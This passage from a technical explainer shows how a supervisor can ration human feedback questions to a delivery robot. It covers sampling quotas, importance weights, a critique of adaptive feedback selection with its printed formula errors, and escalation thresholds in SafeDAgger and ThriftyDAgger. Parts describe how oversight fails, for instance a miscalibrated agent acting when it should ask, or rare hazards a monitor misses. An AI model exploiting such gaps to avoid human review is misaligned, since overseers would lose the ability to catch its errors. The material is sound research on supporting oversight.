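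The supervisor can choose a good split without knowing the error rates precisely, because the standard error of the overall rate stays within about 2% of its minimum for any number of flagged questions between 5 and 25. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, published by Statistics Canada, includes a theorem about this kind of flat region for compromises between proportional and Neyman allocation.

Asking 90 flagged questions and 110 routine ones is a compromise between estimating the overall error rate and estimating expected harm. Both standard errors are then about 28% above their minimums, which may be acceptable if the supervisor needs both figures and can't ask more questions.

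### Undoing the oversampling

If the supervisor divides the questions evenly, the share of errors in the sample will overstate the robot's true error rate. The supervisor should expect 20 errors among the flagged states and 0.5 among the routine ones. Together these make up 10.25% of the sample, about 15 times the true rate.

An *importance weight* corrects for this. It is a state's share in actual use divided by its share in the sample:

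- For a flagged state, 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.
- For a routine state, 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

The weighted error rate is (20 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1.98)/200 = 0.695%, which is correct.

*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) writes the same correction in a more general form:

(1/n) Σ (Qᵢ/Pᵢ) × errorᵢ.

The sum covers all n candidate states. Qᵢ is 1 if the reviewer sees state i and 0 otherwise, Pᵢ is the probability of choosing that state, and errorᵢ is 1 if the action was wrong. The average value of Qᵢ is Pᵢ, so Qᵢ/Pᵢ averages 1 and every state counts equally in the long run. With an even split, Pᵢ is 100/1,000 for a flagged state and 100/99,000 for a routine one, so each flagged answer represents 10 states and each routine answer represents 990. The weights of 0.02 and 1.98 have the same ratio, 1 to 99.

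Imberg and colleagues note that the correction works only if every state has some chance of being selected. If the supervisor asks only about flagged states, weighting the answers cannot recover the error rate in the others.

Weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier, because a few answers now carry most of the weight. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

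For the even split, the effective sample size is 200² / (100 × 0.02² + 100 × 1.98²), or about 102. The 200 answers estimate average performance about as precisely as 102 random ones would, because the flagged answers get very little weight. With 170 flagged questions, the effective sample size falls to about 31.

This formula assumes that answers vary equally in both groups. Flagged answers vary more, and the even split measures that part of the total very well. With the real error rates, the even split is as precise as a random sample of about 141. The figure of 102 is a useful warning before anyone knows the error rates, but the standard errors in the table are more accurate for this log.

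The loss can be severe when the weights are very uneven. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that errors can become very large when selection is strongly biased. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, 2008) describes a method that uses weights to correct the bias and controls their variance, which makes it possible to prove limits on the number of labels a learner needs, although a poor choice of weights can make that number high.

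The weights are easy to calculate in the example because the supervisor fixes the two quotas in advance. If each answer influences the next question, the selection probabilities change as the answers come in. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) explains that corrections are easier to develop when cases arrive in a stream and the learner decides whether to ask about each one. Learners more often choose from a fixed pool, and *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) derives two unbiased corrections for that case. With any method, the log should record each state's selection probability, because calculating the weights requires it.

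### Training on an enriched sample

The supervisor might also use the same 200 answers to train a model that warns the robot of danger. If they train it on the even split without weights, half of its examples will be dangerous states, compared with only 1% of the states in the office.

Suppose that the flags are correct and the model has to recognize dangerous states from camera images. Oversampling multiplies the odds of danger by

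(0.5/0.5) / (0.01/0.99) = 99.

If one in every 1,000 states that look alike is dangerous, the model will predict a 9% chance of danger for each of them. It will predict 50% when the true chance is 1%, and 92% when it is 10%. If the robot stops whenever the predicted chance exceeds 10%, it will stop whenever the true chance exceeds about 0.11%, and so spend much of its day waiting in front of harmless objects.

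The ranking of the states doesn't change, so the model can still pick out the most dangerous ones. To get realistic probabilities, the supervisor can use importance weights in training or divide the predicted odds by 99 afterwards.

Enrichment does less harm if the model's inputs include whatever determined the flag. The two-group model still learns an error rate of 20% for flagged states and 0.5% for routine ones, because adding flagged examples doesn't change how often the robot errs in flagged states. But a model without that information predicts the same error rate for every state, and enrichment raises that prediction from 0.695% to 10.25%.

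Whether to use weights when training a policy is less clear. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* finds that the bias from selecting examples can hurt simple models such as linear regression but help neural networks with many parameters. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* also casts doubt on the value of importance weights in deep learning. A large network may be able to learn the right action in both dangerous and ordinary states, but a simple model often can't fit both well, so the mix of examples determines which it fits better.

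Weights can also cancel the extra influence that oversampling gives to flagged answers. With a weight of 0.02 each, the 100 flagged answers together count for only 1% of the training set, as they would in a random sample. If the aim is to reduce expected harm, each weight should also be multiplied by the harm an error would cause, which here is 100 for a flagged answer and 1 for a routine one. The weights are then 0.02 × 100 = 2 and 1.98 × 1 = 1.98. Because these are nearly equal, training on the even split without weights comes very close to minimizing expected harm in this example. However, the resulting model's probabilities would be badly wrong if someone used them to report how dangerous the office is.

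### Setting quotas before the error rates are known

The calculation of 11 flagged questions used error rates that the supervisor is trying to find out. One solution is to spend part of the budget on a pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a way of checking a model's outputs in two stages:

1. Ask about ten random cases in each stratum.
2. Estimate each stratum's accuracy as (number correct + ½)/(10 + 1), and from it the standard deviation.
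3. Divide the remaining questions in proportion to the number of cases left in each stratum multiplied by that standard deviation.

The added half keeps the estimated standard deviation above zero when all ten answers agree. Otherwise, a stratum with no errors in the pilot would seem to need no more questions.

In the robot's log, a typical pilot would find two errors in the ten flagged states and none in the ten routine ones. The estimated standard deviations would be 0.42 for flagged states and 0.21 for routine ones. The routine estimate is about three times too high, but the rule would still assign about four of the remaining 180 questions to flagged states. Including the pilot, flagged states would get 14 questions, close to the best number of 11. If the supervisor also weighted errors by their harm, 100 for flagged states and 1 for routine ones, flagged states would get about 130 questions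 in total rather than the ideal 170, which would raise the standard error of expected harm by about 9%.

*TS-Neyman* (2026) updates the split after every answer instead of once. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), which adapts the method, gives the score that decides which stratum gets the next question as proportional to

N²σ²/(n(n + 1)),

where N is the stratum's size, n is the number of answers so far, and σ² is its variance. This is how much one more answer would reduce the variance of the estimated total, because 1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1)). The method draws σ² at random from the values that the answers so far make plausible. A stratum with few answers will sometimes get a high draw and receive more questions, so one lucky run of correct answers is less likely to exclude it.

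*TS-Neyman* warns that very small pilots, delayed answers and unequal costs can still distort early choices. It recommends setting a minimum quota for every stratum and deciding in advance which subgroups to report on. Otherwise, a method that aims only for a precise overall average may leave the supervisor with almost no evidence about the group of most concern.

Minimum quotas also help when states arrive one at a time. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that must choose when to ask for feedback on a budget that grows over time. Asking whenever the budget allows works well if situations arrive at random and the budget follows a schedule fixed beforehand. But it fails in an example with two situations, where an adversary presents the first whenever the budget has just grown and the second whenever it hasn't.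 The agent uses every question on the first situation and learns nothing about the second, so its total regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

An office timetable could have the same effect without any adversary. If the supervisor's questions become available each morning, when the robot is in the corridors, and it passes the stairs only in the afternoon, questions about the corridors could use up the budget. Efroni and colleagues avoid this by asking only where the agent is uncertain enough, meaning that its confidence interval is wider than about one over the square root of the remaining budget. A supervisor could also reserve some questions for the afternoon.

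### When the flag is wrong

All these splits depend on the flag. If it marks the wrong states, a supervisor who follows it closely may learn less than one who ignores it. Neyman warned in 1934 that a wrong adjustment can produce a larger variance than proportional sampling. He considered proportional sampling the best general advice when researchers don't yet know which characteristics they will study.

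A useless flag does little harm if the supervisor departs only slightly from proportional sampling. If flagged and unflagged states had the same error rate, asking about 11 flagged states instead of 2 would raise the variance of the overall estimate by about 4%. Asking about 170 would make the variance more than six times as large.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such mistakes on real data. One set of tests used 19 question-answering systems that had each answered the same 1,000 questions. People had judged whether the evidence cited for each answer supported it. The researchers hid these judgments, sorted each system's answers into ten strata by an automatic score, and revealed the judgments for only 250 answers. They compared proportional quotas with quotas that gave more labels to strata where the automatic scores implied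 greater uncertainty.

The uneven quotas reduced the squared error of the estimate for 13 of the 19 systems, with results ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, human judgments in the five lowest-scoring strata did not vary, so moving labels elsewhere lost no precision. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top stratum were close to 1, which implied that almost every answer there was well supported, but people had accepted only 77% of them. The quota for that stratum fell from 25 labels to five, although the estimate needed more labels there.

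That failure resembles the robot's reward leaving out the vase. A score can be wrong but have high confidence, and a quota based on that score then prevents the reviewer from seeing the evidence that would correct it. Liu and colleagues found that making the automatic judgments more confident worsened the uneven quotas in 26 of 27 configurations. Making them less confident usually moved the quotas closer to proportional and reduced the error in 20.

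Pilots did not reliably solve the problem. Liu and colleagues combined quotas learned from a pilot with quotas based on the scores. This improved on the scores alone for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but it helped in only one of eight configurations in tests on people's preferences between responses. Reusing pilot answers can also bias the final estimate, because those answers influenced which ones were collected next. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time.

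Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata. The strata often helped, and for one system, ignoring them nearly tripled the squared error. But their recommendation is for estimating average performance. When estimating the robot's expected harm, proportional sampling gives only two questions about flagged states, and the standard error is larger than the expected harm itself. The supervisor therefore has to rely on the flag to some extent, while limiting the damage if it is wrong.

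A supervisor can do this by reserving some questions for routine states drawn at random. The optimal split for estimating expected harm already includes 30 such questions. Raising that to 60 increases the standard error of expected harm by only about 5%, from 0.033 to 0.035, and reduces the standard error of the overall error rate from 1.28 percentage points to 0.90. If a fault made the robot err in 5% of routine states, the chance of seeing at least one such error would be 79% with 30 questions and 95% with 60.

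Design theory also supports spreading out some of the questions. *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (2025) compares designs that minimize average prediction variance with designs that limit the worst bias. Considering only variance leads to the I-optimal design, which relies on the model, while considering only worst-case bias leads to a uniform design, which spreads observations evenly over the cases of interest. For the robot, a uniform design would be a random sample of the log. The less the supervisor trusts the flag, the closer the split of questions should be to the split in that sample.

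The reserved states have to be chosen at random. If the reviewer instead picks routine states that look suspicious, they may find more errors, but the selection probabilities needed for the weights will be unknown. Searches for suspicious states should have a separate budget.

A reserve gives little protection against a rare hazard. Suppose that 100 of the 99,000 routine states are beside a vase the flag missed, that the robot always errs there, and that each error causes 100 units of harm. These states together cause 10,000 units of harm, half as much as all the flagged states, but 60 random questions have only about a 6% chance of including any of them.

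Even if the supervisor finds one by luck, the weighted estimate will be far too high. With 60 routine questions, each answer represents 1,650 states, so a single error that does 100 units of harm adds 165,000 units to the estimate. The true total for the whole log is about 30,000. The answer is more useful for finding similar states than for estimating harm. The supervisor can look for other states near a glass object, put them in their own stratum, and ask about several of them.

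## A method worked through: clustering states and following the surprises

*Adaptive feedback selection* automatically follows up surprising answers. It groups states by their features, asks a person about a few states from every group, and then directs more of its questions to the groups where the answers differed most from the model's predictions. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) described an early version in *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. The journal version, which they published with three colleagues in February 2026, sets out the algorithm line by line, but some of the printed lines can't be right.

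The method aims to teach the robot about harms its reward leaves out. A person labels actions as causing no harm, mild harm or severe harm. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, learns from those labels to predict the harm in states the person has not labeled. The robot then adds a penalty of 0, 5 or 10 for each action, depending on the predicted label, and plans a new route.

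The learning goes in rounds, each with a batch of N states:

1. Sort all the states into K clusters by their features.
2. Give each cluster a weight. In the first round the weights are equal. Later, a cluster's weight is its share of the total surprise that the last round's answers produced.
3. Multiply each weight by N and round down, but take at least one state from every cluster. Draw the states at random within each cluster.
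4. If rounding leaves any questions over, give them to the cluster with the largest weight.
5. Choose a question format, such as approving an action or demonstrating a safe one, and use it for the whole batch.
6. If the person answers, record the labels, retrain the classifier and update the score of that format.
7. Subtract the format's cost from the budget. Start again unless the budget has run out or the classifier already matches the answers closely.

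### Measuring the surprise

The surprise in a state is its *learning gap*, which Anand and Saisubramanian measure as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p̂ ‖ q̂) = Σ p̂(l) ln(p̂(l)/q̂(l)).

The sum is over the three labels l. Here p̂(l) is the share of the state's actions with label l, as determined by the person's answers, and q̂(l) is the share the classifier predicted *before* it learned from the latest answers. Using the later predictions would hide the classifier's mistake, because a retrained classifier may fit the new answers perfectly.

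In the article's example, a state has four actions and the classifier predicts that all of them are harmless, so q̂ = (1, 0, 0). The person then reports that one action causes severe harm, so p̂ = (0.75, 0, 0.25). Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that the prediction was wrong and that the cluster needs more questions. But the last term of the sum is 0.25 × ln(0.25/0), which is infinite, so step 2 divides infinity by infinity. The first reported harm will usually cause this problem, because the classifier starts out predicting no harm anywhere.

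The standard remedy is smoothing, which gives every label a small minimum probability. If the prediction becomes (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the gap is

0.75 ln(0.75/0.98) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.01) ≈ 0.60.

With a minimum of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the gap would be 1.17. The published formula has no smoothing term, so anyone who implements it has to choose one, and the choice affects how strongly a single unexpected harm attracts later questions.

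A smoothed gap is smaller for a false alarm than for a missed hazard, which suits a safety method. If the classifier had predicted that one action was severely harmful and the person called all four harmless, the gap would be about 0.30, half the gap for the missed hazard. However, a missed mild harm produces the same gap as a missed severe one, because the formula treats the labels as unordered categories.

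The formula also ignores which action carries which label. Suppose the classifier predicts that turning left beside the vase breaks it and turning right is safe, when the reverse is true. One action in four is severely harmful under both the predicted and the true labels, so p̂ and q̂ are identical and the gap is zero. The robot would steer into the vase and ask no extra questions about the cluster. In the first version, from December 2024, Anand and Saisubramanian compared the labels action by action, but that formula used severity labels where it needed probabilities. Counting the actions the classifier mislabeled, with more weight on severe harms, would avoid all of these problems.

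Actions that nobody has asked about cause another problem. Anand and Saisubramanian describe the record of answers as starting with random labels. If the person approves one action in a corridor and the other three still have random labels, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the three looks harmful, which makes the corridor seem surprising for no reason. Their worked example instead labels these actions harmless, which avoids the false surprises but treats the lack of an answer as evidence of safety. It would be better to leave those actions out of the calculation.

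### One round with 20 questions

Suppose the delivery robot's states fall into three clusters: places near a stand, doorways, and open corridor. In the first round, each cluster's share of 20 questions is 6.67, which rounds down to 6. The two spare questions go to one of the tied clusters. The answers give average gaps of 0.60 near stands, 0.15 in doorways and 0.05 in the corridor. Anand and Saisubramanian call this average the cluster's *information gain*. The next round works out as follows.

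| Cluster | Information gain | Weight | Weight × 20 | Rounded down | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a stand | 0.60 | 0.75 | 15 | 15 | 16 |
| Doorways | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 3.75 | 3 | 3 |
| Open corridor | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |

Rounding leaves one spare question, which goes to the stands because they have the largest weight.

If those 16 answers teach the classifier to recognize stands, later answers about them will no longer be surprising. Gains of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05 in the following round would give the stands 4 questions, the doorways 12 and the corridor 4. The method shifts questions away from a cluster once the classifier has learned to predict the answers there. The article's introduction describes a different rule, which weights each cluster in proportion to the number of side effects found there. Under that rule, the stands would keep getting most of the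 questions long after the robot had learned to avoid them.

A cluster's weight does not depend on its size, unlike in the allocation rules for measuring an error rate. A cluster of 100 states and one of 90,000 receive the same number of questions if their gains are equal. Importance weights can correct for this if the answers are also used for measurement.

The method has two smaller faults when the numbers are extreme. If no answer is surprising, every gain is zero and step 2 divides zero by zero. Going back to equal weights would fix this. And if the weights are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, rounding down gives 19, 0 and 0, the minimum raises the zeros to ones, and the robot asks 21 questions instead of 20.

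### What one question per cluster can miss

The minimum of one question keeps the method from abandoning a cluster for good, but it is a weak safeguard if a hazard occupies only a small part of the cluster. Suppose 5% of the corridor states are beside a glass partition. If the robot asks about one random corridor state per round, it has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing the partition in all of the first ten rounds. It would need 45 rounds for a 90% chance of finding it.

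The odds are worse if each question concerns a single action. In the approval format, the robot picks actions at random and asks whether each one is acceptable. If one of four actions hits the glass, a question about a random corridor state reveals the hazard with probability 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, and ten questions miss it 88% of the time.

Even if a question happens to reveal the glass partition, few of the later questions may be about it. Suppose the corridor's one question does so and produces a gap of 0.60, while the other clusters have gains of 0.05. The corridor then gets 18 of the next 20 questions. But the robot draws those 18 states at random from the whole cluster, so only about one will be near the partition. If the rest produce no surprise, the average gap drops to roughly 0.03 and the algorithm shifts its questions to other clusters. The algorithm groups states by features alone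 and never splits a cluster because of an answer, so a supervisor would have to notice the partition and give it its own cluster.

### What each format teaches the robot

Most methods ask every question in the same format. Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose among several, because a person might be willing to give detailed corrections near a vase but only quick approvals in a corridor. The algorithm converts every reply into the same three labels, which introduces errors that vary by format.

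| Format | What the person does | What the robot records | How the record can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action | A rejected action causes severe harm | The harm may be mild |
| Correction | Watches the robot and replaces an unacceptable action | Every action except the replacement causes severe harm | Other actions may also be safe |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The chosen action is safe and the other causes severe harm | Both may be safe, or both harmful |
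| Demonstration | Shows a safe action | The robot's own choice causes severe harm if it differs | The robot's choice may be just as safe |

Most of these errors make the robot too cautious, but ranking can also make it treat a harmful action as safe. If both actions would break the vase, the person still has to pick one, and the robot records that action as safe. Correction has the same problem when every action causes some harm, because the person then names the least harmful one. In the annotated versions of approval and correction, the person also reports how severe the harm is. This prevents the robot from treating a mild harm as severe, but takes the person more effort.

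In simulations for the first version, Anand and Saisubramanian found that corrections alone taught the robot to avoid harm with the least feedback, though corrections require constant supervision. Approvals needed many more answers but became considerably more useful when combined with corrections. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task but after them in a task with vases. This difference would have been hard to predict, which is a fair argument for letting the robot choose which feedback to request as it goes.

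The rule for choosing is to pick the format f with the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε)).

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will reply in that format, C(f) is the time or effort a reply takes, t is the round number, n(f) is how often the person has replied in that format, and ε is a small constant. The square root is a bonus for formats the robot has rarely used. Anand and Saisubramanian call V(f) the format's information gain.

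They describe the chosen format as the one that maximizes information gain, but V(f) is in the denominator, so a larger gain lowers the score. Suppose approvals have ψ = 0.9, C = 1 and V = 0.1, while corrections have ψ = 0.6, C = 2 and V = 0.4. Without the bonus, the printed rule gives 9 for approvals and 0.75 for corrections, so the robot would ask for approvals. With V in the numerator, the scores would be 0.09 and 0.12, and the robot would ask for corrections. The same formula appears in both the 2024 and 2026 versions.

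Dividing by V(f) may not be a simple misprint. The algorithm calculates V(f) by comparing the answers with the predictions of the *retrained* classifier, and according to the article, this comparison measures how well the agent has learned from the feedback. A small V(f) then means that the classifier learned the answers well, so dividing by it would favor formats that are easy to learn from. That makes the formula more sensible, but V(f) would no longer be an information gain, because a format that gave the robot no new information would also produce a small V(f) and score highly.

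V(f) also starts at zero for every format. If a program treats division by zero as infinity, each format has an infinite score until its first use, so the robot tries them all. But if a classifier fits one batch perfectly, V(f) returns to zero, and the robot could then ask in that format forever.

### Stopping

The questions should stop when the budget runs out, or when the gap between the answers and the retrained classifier's predictions is no more than a threshold δ in every state. The loop as Anand and Saisubramanian print it continues while

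the budget is above zero *or* every state's gap is at most δ.

With that condition, the loop keeps running when the fit is good, even after the budget runs out. It should continue only while the budget is above zero *and* at least one state's gap is greater than δ.

The corrected rule can still miss a hazard nobody has mentioned, because it checks only whether the classifier reproduces the answers it has received. If the robot has never asked about the vase and its record labels unasked actions as harmless, the gap there is zero.

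The algorithm subtracts C(f) from the budget once per round, however many states the batch contains and whether or not the person replies, so the budget is not a count of questions.

### Three simulated tasks

In the journal article, Anand and Saisubramanian test the method in three simulated tasks, with a program answering in place of a person. In one, a robot crosses a city, where driving on grass is a mild harm and driving on grass with puddles is severe. In another, a robot has to reach a goal past vases, and breaking one is a mild harm on carpet and severe on a hard floor. In the last, a robot pushes a box through hazard zones and can avoid harm by wrapping the box first. The alternatives they compare include choosing states at random, choosing the least demanding format, and choosing the format the person is most likely to answer. They report that their method consistently matched or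 beat the alternatives. Stopping early when the gap was small gave results comparable to using a full budget of 400.

These tasks were unusually favorable to clustering. In the navigation task, the features were the type of surface and the presence of a puddle, and the three clusters were concrete, dry grass and grass with puddles, so each cluster contained only one level of harm. The same was true of the vase task, where the features were the vase and the carpet. One annotated answer per cluster could have revealed nearly the whole pattern, and no cluster contained a rare hazard that the one-question minimum could miss. The designers had already solved the hard part of the problem by choosing the features that mattered before any questions were asked.

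Anand and Saisubramanian also tried two clusters instead of three in these tasks, which forced at least one cluster to mix different kinds of state. More clusters generally gave better results. The journal article leaves out a fourth task that was in the first version, the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. The clusters for Freeway were based on the coordinates of ten cars, and it was the least tidy test of the clustering.

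Avoiding harm also raises the cost of the robot's route. The table shows the average cost of completing each task at a budget of 400.

| Task | Robot that knows the true penalties | Robot that ignores side effects | Reward inference | Adaptive feedback selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 51.4 | 36.1 | 40.1 | 64.8 |
| Vase | 54.5 | 36.0 | 37.4 | 52.7 |
| Pushing a box | 44.6 | 39.8 | 42.2 | 48.3 |

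*Reward inference*, a method from Ghosal and colleagues (2023), chooses a format by estimating how reliably the person answers in it. It completed the tasks efficiently but caused more harm.

Anand and Saisubramanian describe their method as avoiding harm without substantially affecting the task. That fits the vase and box tasks, where the difference from the fully informed robot, which knew the true penalties, is within the margin of error. In navigation, the method's costs were 26% higher than the fully informed robot's, a difference several times larger than the standard errors. This may be partly because of how replies are converted into labels, since a robot that records dry grass as a severe harm will take long detours around it. In the first version, the method's cost was 49.2 (standard error 13.7) for navigation and 63.0 for the vase task. The task with the excess cost therefore changed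 between versions, while the figures for the other methods stayed the same.

### Thirty people and a robot arm

The strongest evidence comes from a study in which 30 people, aged 18 to 72, taught a real robot arm. The arm had to carry a plush toy and a rigid box across a table with fragile and sturdy obstacles on it. Hitting something fragile with the toy was a mild harm, and hitting it with the box was a severe one. Each participant taught the robot in four ways, in varying order, and after each one watched the arm carry out what it had learned. Anand and Saisubramanian report these average penalties:

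| Teaching method | Average penalty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive feedback selection | 3.83 | 1.21 |
| Same, but with random states | 11.55 | 1.57 |
| Same, but with demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 |
| Reward inference | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The comparison with random states is the most useful for a supervisor, because only the choice of states differed. Choosing them by cluster and surprise cut the penalty by two-thirds, a difference of nearly four standard errors. Letting the robot vary the format made a similar difference. Both results are convincing for this task, though the robot's description of each state again included everything that determined the harm: the object in its grip, whether there was an obstacle and whether the obstacle was fragile. The participants had also seen examples of safe and harmful behavior, so the study doesn't show that the method can uncover a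 hazard nobody has thought of.

The method's 1.17-point advantage over reward inference is much less certain, since it is only about one standard error of the method's average penalty. Reward inference always produced a penalty of 5.00, so a simple test can treat that figure as fixed, and the resulting p-value is about 0.34. The article presents this comparison as confirmation that the method reduces harm but reports no significance test for the penalties.

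The standard error also implies that results varied a lot between participants. If it measures the variation across the 30 people, the standard deviation was about 6.6, larger than the average. Since penalties can't be negative, at least one participant's robot must have incurred a penalty of about 15 or more, three times the penalty for reward inference. A supervisor who cares about the worst outcome might reasonably prefer reward inference, because its penalty was 5 every time.

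Participants rated their workload on a scale from 1 to 7. Approvals were the least demanding format, with an average of 2.11, and demonstrations the most, with 2.62. That small difference was the only significant one between formats (p = 0.026). Across the four teaching methods, the averages were 2.34 for adaptive feedback selection, 2.26 with random states, 2.56 with demonstrations only and 2.64 for reward inference. The only significant difference Anand and Saisubramanian report between these methods is the one between random states and reward inference (p = 0.033). Letting the robot vary the format may therefore have made the work slightly easier, but there is no sign that choosing better states did. All the averages are low, and the sessions lasted about an hour, so the study can't show how people would cope with a full day of questions.

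Participants rated the robot more competent after adaptive feedback selection (7.04 out of 9) than after the versions with random states or a fixed format (both 5.88). Reward inference scored 6.68, which was not significantly lower than adaptive feedback selection.

Participants rated the questions themselves less favorably. They gave an average of 3.14 out of 7 when asked how well the chosen states matched the ones they thought important for learning, and 3.79 for the choice of formats. Neither rating differed significantly between the four methods. Anand and Saisubramanian interpret the scores as a sign that people found the questions relevant, which is hard to reconcile with averages below the scale's midpoint of 4.

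A low rating doesn't necessarily mean that the robot chose badly. The method looks for states where the robot's model is wrong, and a person watching the arm can't easily tell what the model has already learned. A question about an empty part of the table may look pointless even if the robot wrongly expects harm there. But some questions will be pointless, because the method asks at least one per cluster and picks states within clusters at random, and we can't tell the two kinds apart from the ratings.

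## Deciding during a run whether to stop and ask

Adaptive feedback selection starts with a complete list of states, so it can compare them before asking about any. A robot in the middle of its rounds sees one state at a time and has to decide immediately whether to *escalate*, meaning pause and hand the decision to a person. It can't rank states it hasn't reached, so it needs a threshold, a level of risk above which it asks.

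Efroni and colleagues prove a lower bound on the regret of an agent that learns from the answers to a limited number of questions. With A actions, T rounds and B questions, every method has some problem on which its regret is at least proportional to T√(A/B), so four times as many questions only halve this minimum. If all the questions come in the last B rounds, the agent makes nearly all its choices before it has learned anything. When every round presents the same choice, asking at the start is as good as any other schedule, because the answers help in all later rounds. This schedule suits a human who only needs to teach the agent, but it leaves an overseer no questions for preventing accidents later.

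### When a question is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from two costs. Suppose the robot's planned action is right with probability p. If it acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of an error. If it asks, it pays the cost of asking, and the person supplies the right action. Asking is therefore cheaper when

p < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error).

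If the penalty is 1 for asking a question and 50 for making an error, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. A robot with a 97% chance of being right should therefore still ask.

The p in this rule is the true probability, but the robot has only an estimate. Suppose it is right 90% of the time but reports 99% confidence. It acts because 0.99 is above the threshold, and its expected loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5, compared with 1 for asking. An agent whose estimates are nine points too high behaves as if the threshold were 0.89.

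DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction, though not equally. A robot whose estimates run nine points too low never reports more than 91%, so it always asks, which adds at most 1 in avoidable cost per decision. If its estimates run nine points too high, the avoidable cost can reach 4.5.

The derivation also assumes that the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption for a small language model that can hand its work to a stronger one. If the helper is right 97% of the time, asking costs 1 + 0.03 × 50 = 2.5 on average, and the threshold falls to 0.95.

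The threshold also depends on how the answer will be used. Suppose the robot will pass the same stand ten times and one answer would settle its behavior there for good. The answer then removes ten chances of an error, so asking is worthwhile whenever 1 is less than 10 × (1 − p) × 50, and the threshold rises to 0.998. If questions are limited, however, and each one saved for later would prevent 4 units of harm on average, a question asked now must prevent more than 5 units of harm to be worthwhile, and the threshold drops to 0.90.

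Sometimes the robot should wait even though p is below the threshold. Suppose p is 0.9 and one more step will give the camera a clear view that settles whether the planned action is right. Waiting reduces the expected number of questions from 1 to 0.1, because there is only a 10% chance that the robot will still have to ask. Shaikh proves, under a simplifying assumption about how evidence arrives, that the best policy still compares the probability of success with a threshold, but the threshold changes during the run.

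Shaikh tested a simpler version, with a constant threshold, on two coding models of different sizes. Handing over partway through an answer did better than checking the finished answer at equal cost, and the estimate of success became more accurate as the answer progressed. Shaikh had preregistered both predictions, along with a third that the test didn't confirm.

### Robots that hand over control

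Roboticists used thresholds of this kind long before language-model agents existed. In *confidence-based autonomy*, which Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso developed in the late 2000s, a robot learns from demonstrations and asks for another whenever its confidence in its chosen action drops below a threshold. A small change in the threshold can greatly change how often the robot asks. If the delivery robot's confidence is spread evenly between 0.95 and 0.99 over its 10,000 daily steps, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.96 adds 2,500 questions a day.

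Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, train a second network to decide when the learner should hand control to the expert. Their method, SafeDAgger, extends DAgger, which asks the expert about every state the learner visits. The second network predicts whether the learner's steering differs from the expert's by more than a fixed amount. When it predicts a larger difference, the expert drives, and SafeDAgger adds only those states to the training set. In a racing simulator, with a program as the expert, SafeDAgger needed far fewer queries than DAgger and completed more laps without a crash.

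Zhang and Cho's measure covers the steering angle and ignores the brake. A car that steers straight at a stationary lorry without braking therefore counts as safe, because the expert would brake but steer the same way. More generally, the size of the difference between two actions does not show how much the difference matters. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ThriftyDAgger* that a robot gripper moving through open space can stray a long way from the expert's path without harm, while a slight deviation can ruin a grasp.

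ThriftyDAgger asks for help in a state if either of two scores is high:

- *Novelty* is committee disagreement, measured here by how much the policies' actions vary.
- *Risk* is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from this state if it carries on by itself. The estimate discounts success that lies further in the future.

The user sets a target for how often the robot asks, such as at 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold at the level that only 1% of earlier states exceeded. Once a person has taken over, the robot gets control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below the median, which keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth.

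Because each score has its own 1% threshold, the total can approach 2%. In the main experiment, novelty triggered a handover at 1.15% of steps and risk at another 0.79%. The total is almost twice the target, although Hoque and colleagues describe both rates as roughly within the budget. A target rate also doesn't reflect how much harm errors would do. A robot that asks at 1% of steps will ask about 100 times on an ordinary day, even if its errors couldn't damage anything.

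In that experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Every method started from the same 30 demonstrations.

| Method | Handovers per run in training | Human actions per run in training | Successes alone, out of 100 | Successes with help, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | none | none | 24 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 | 17 |
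| LazyDAgger (SafeDAgger with longer handovers) | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 | 11 |
| HG-DAgger (the person decides when to step in) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 | 18 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 | 20 |

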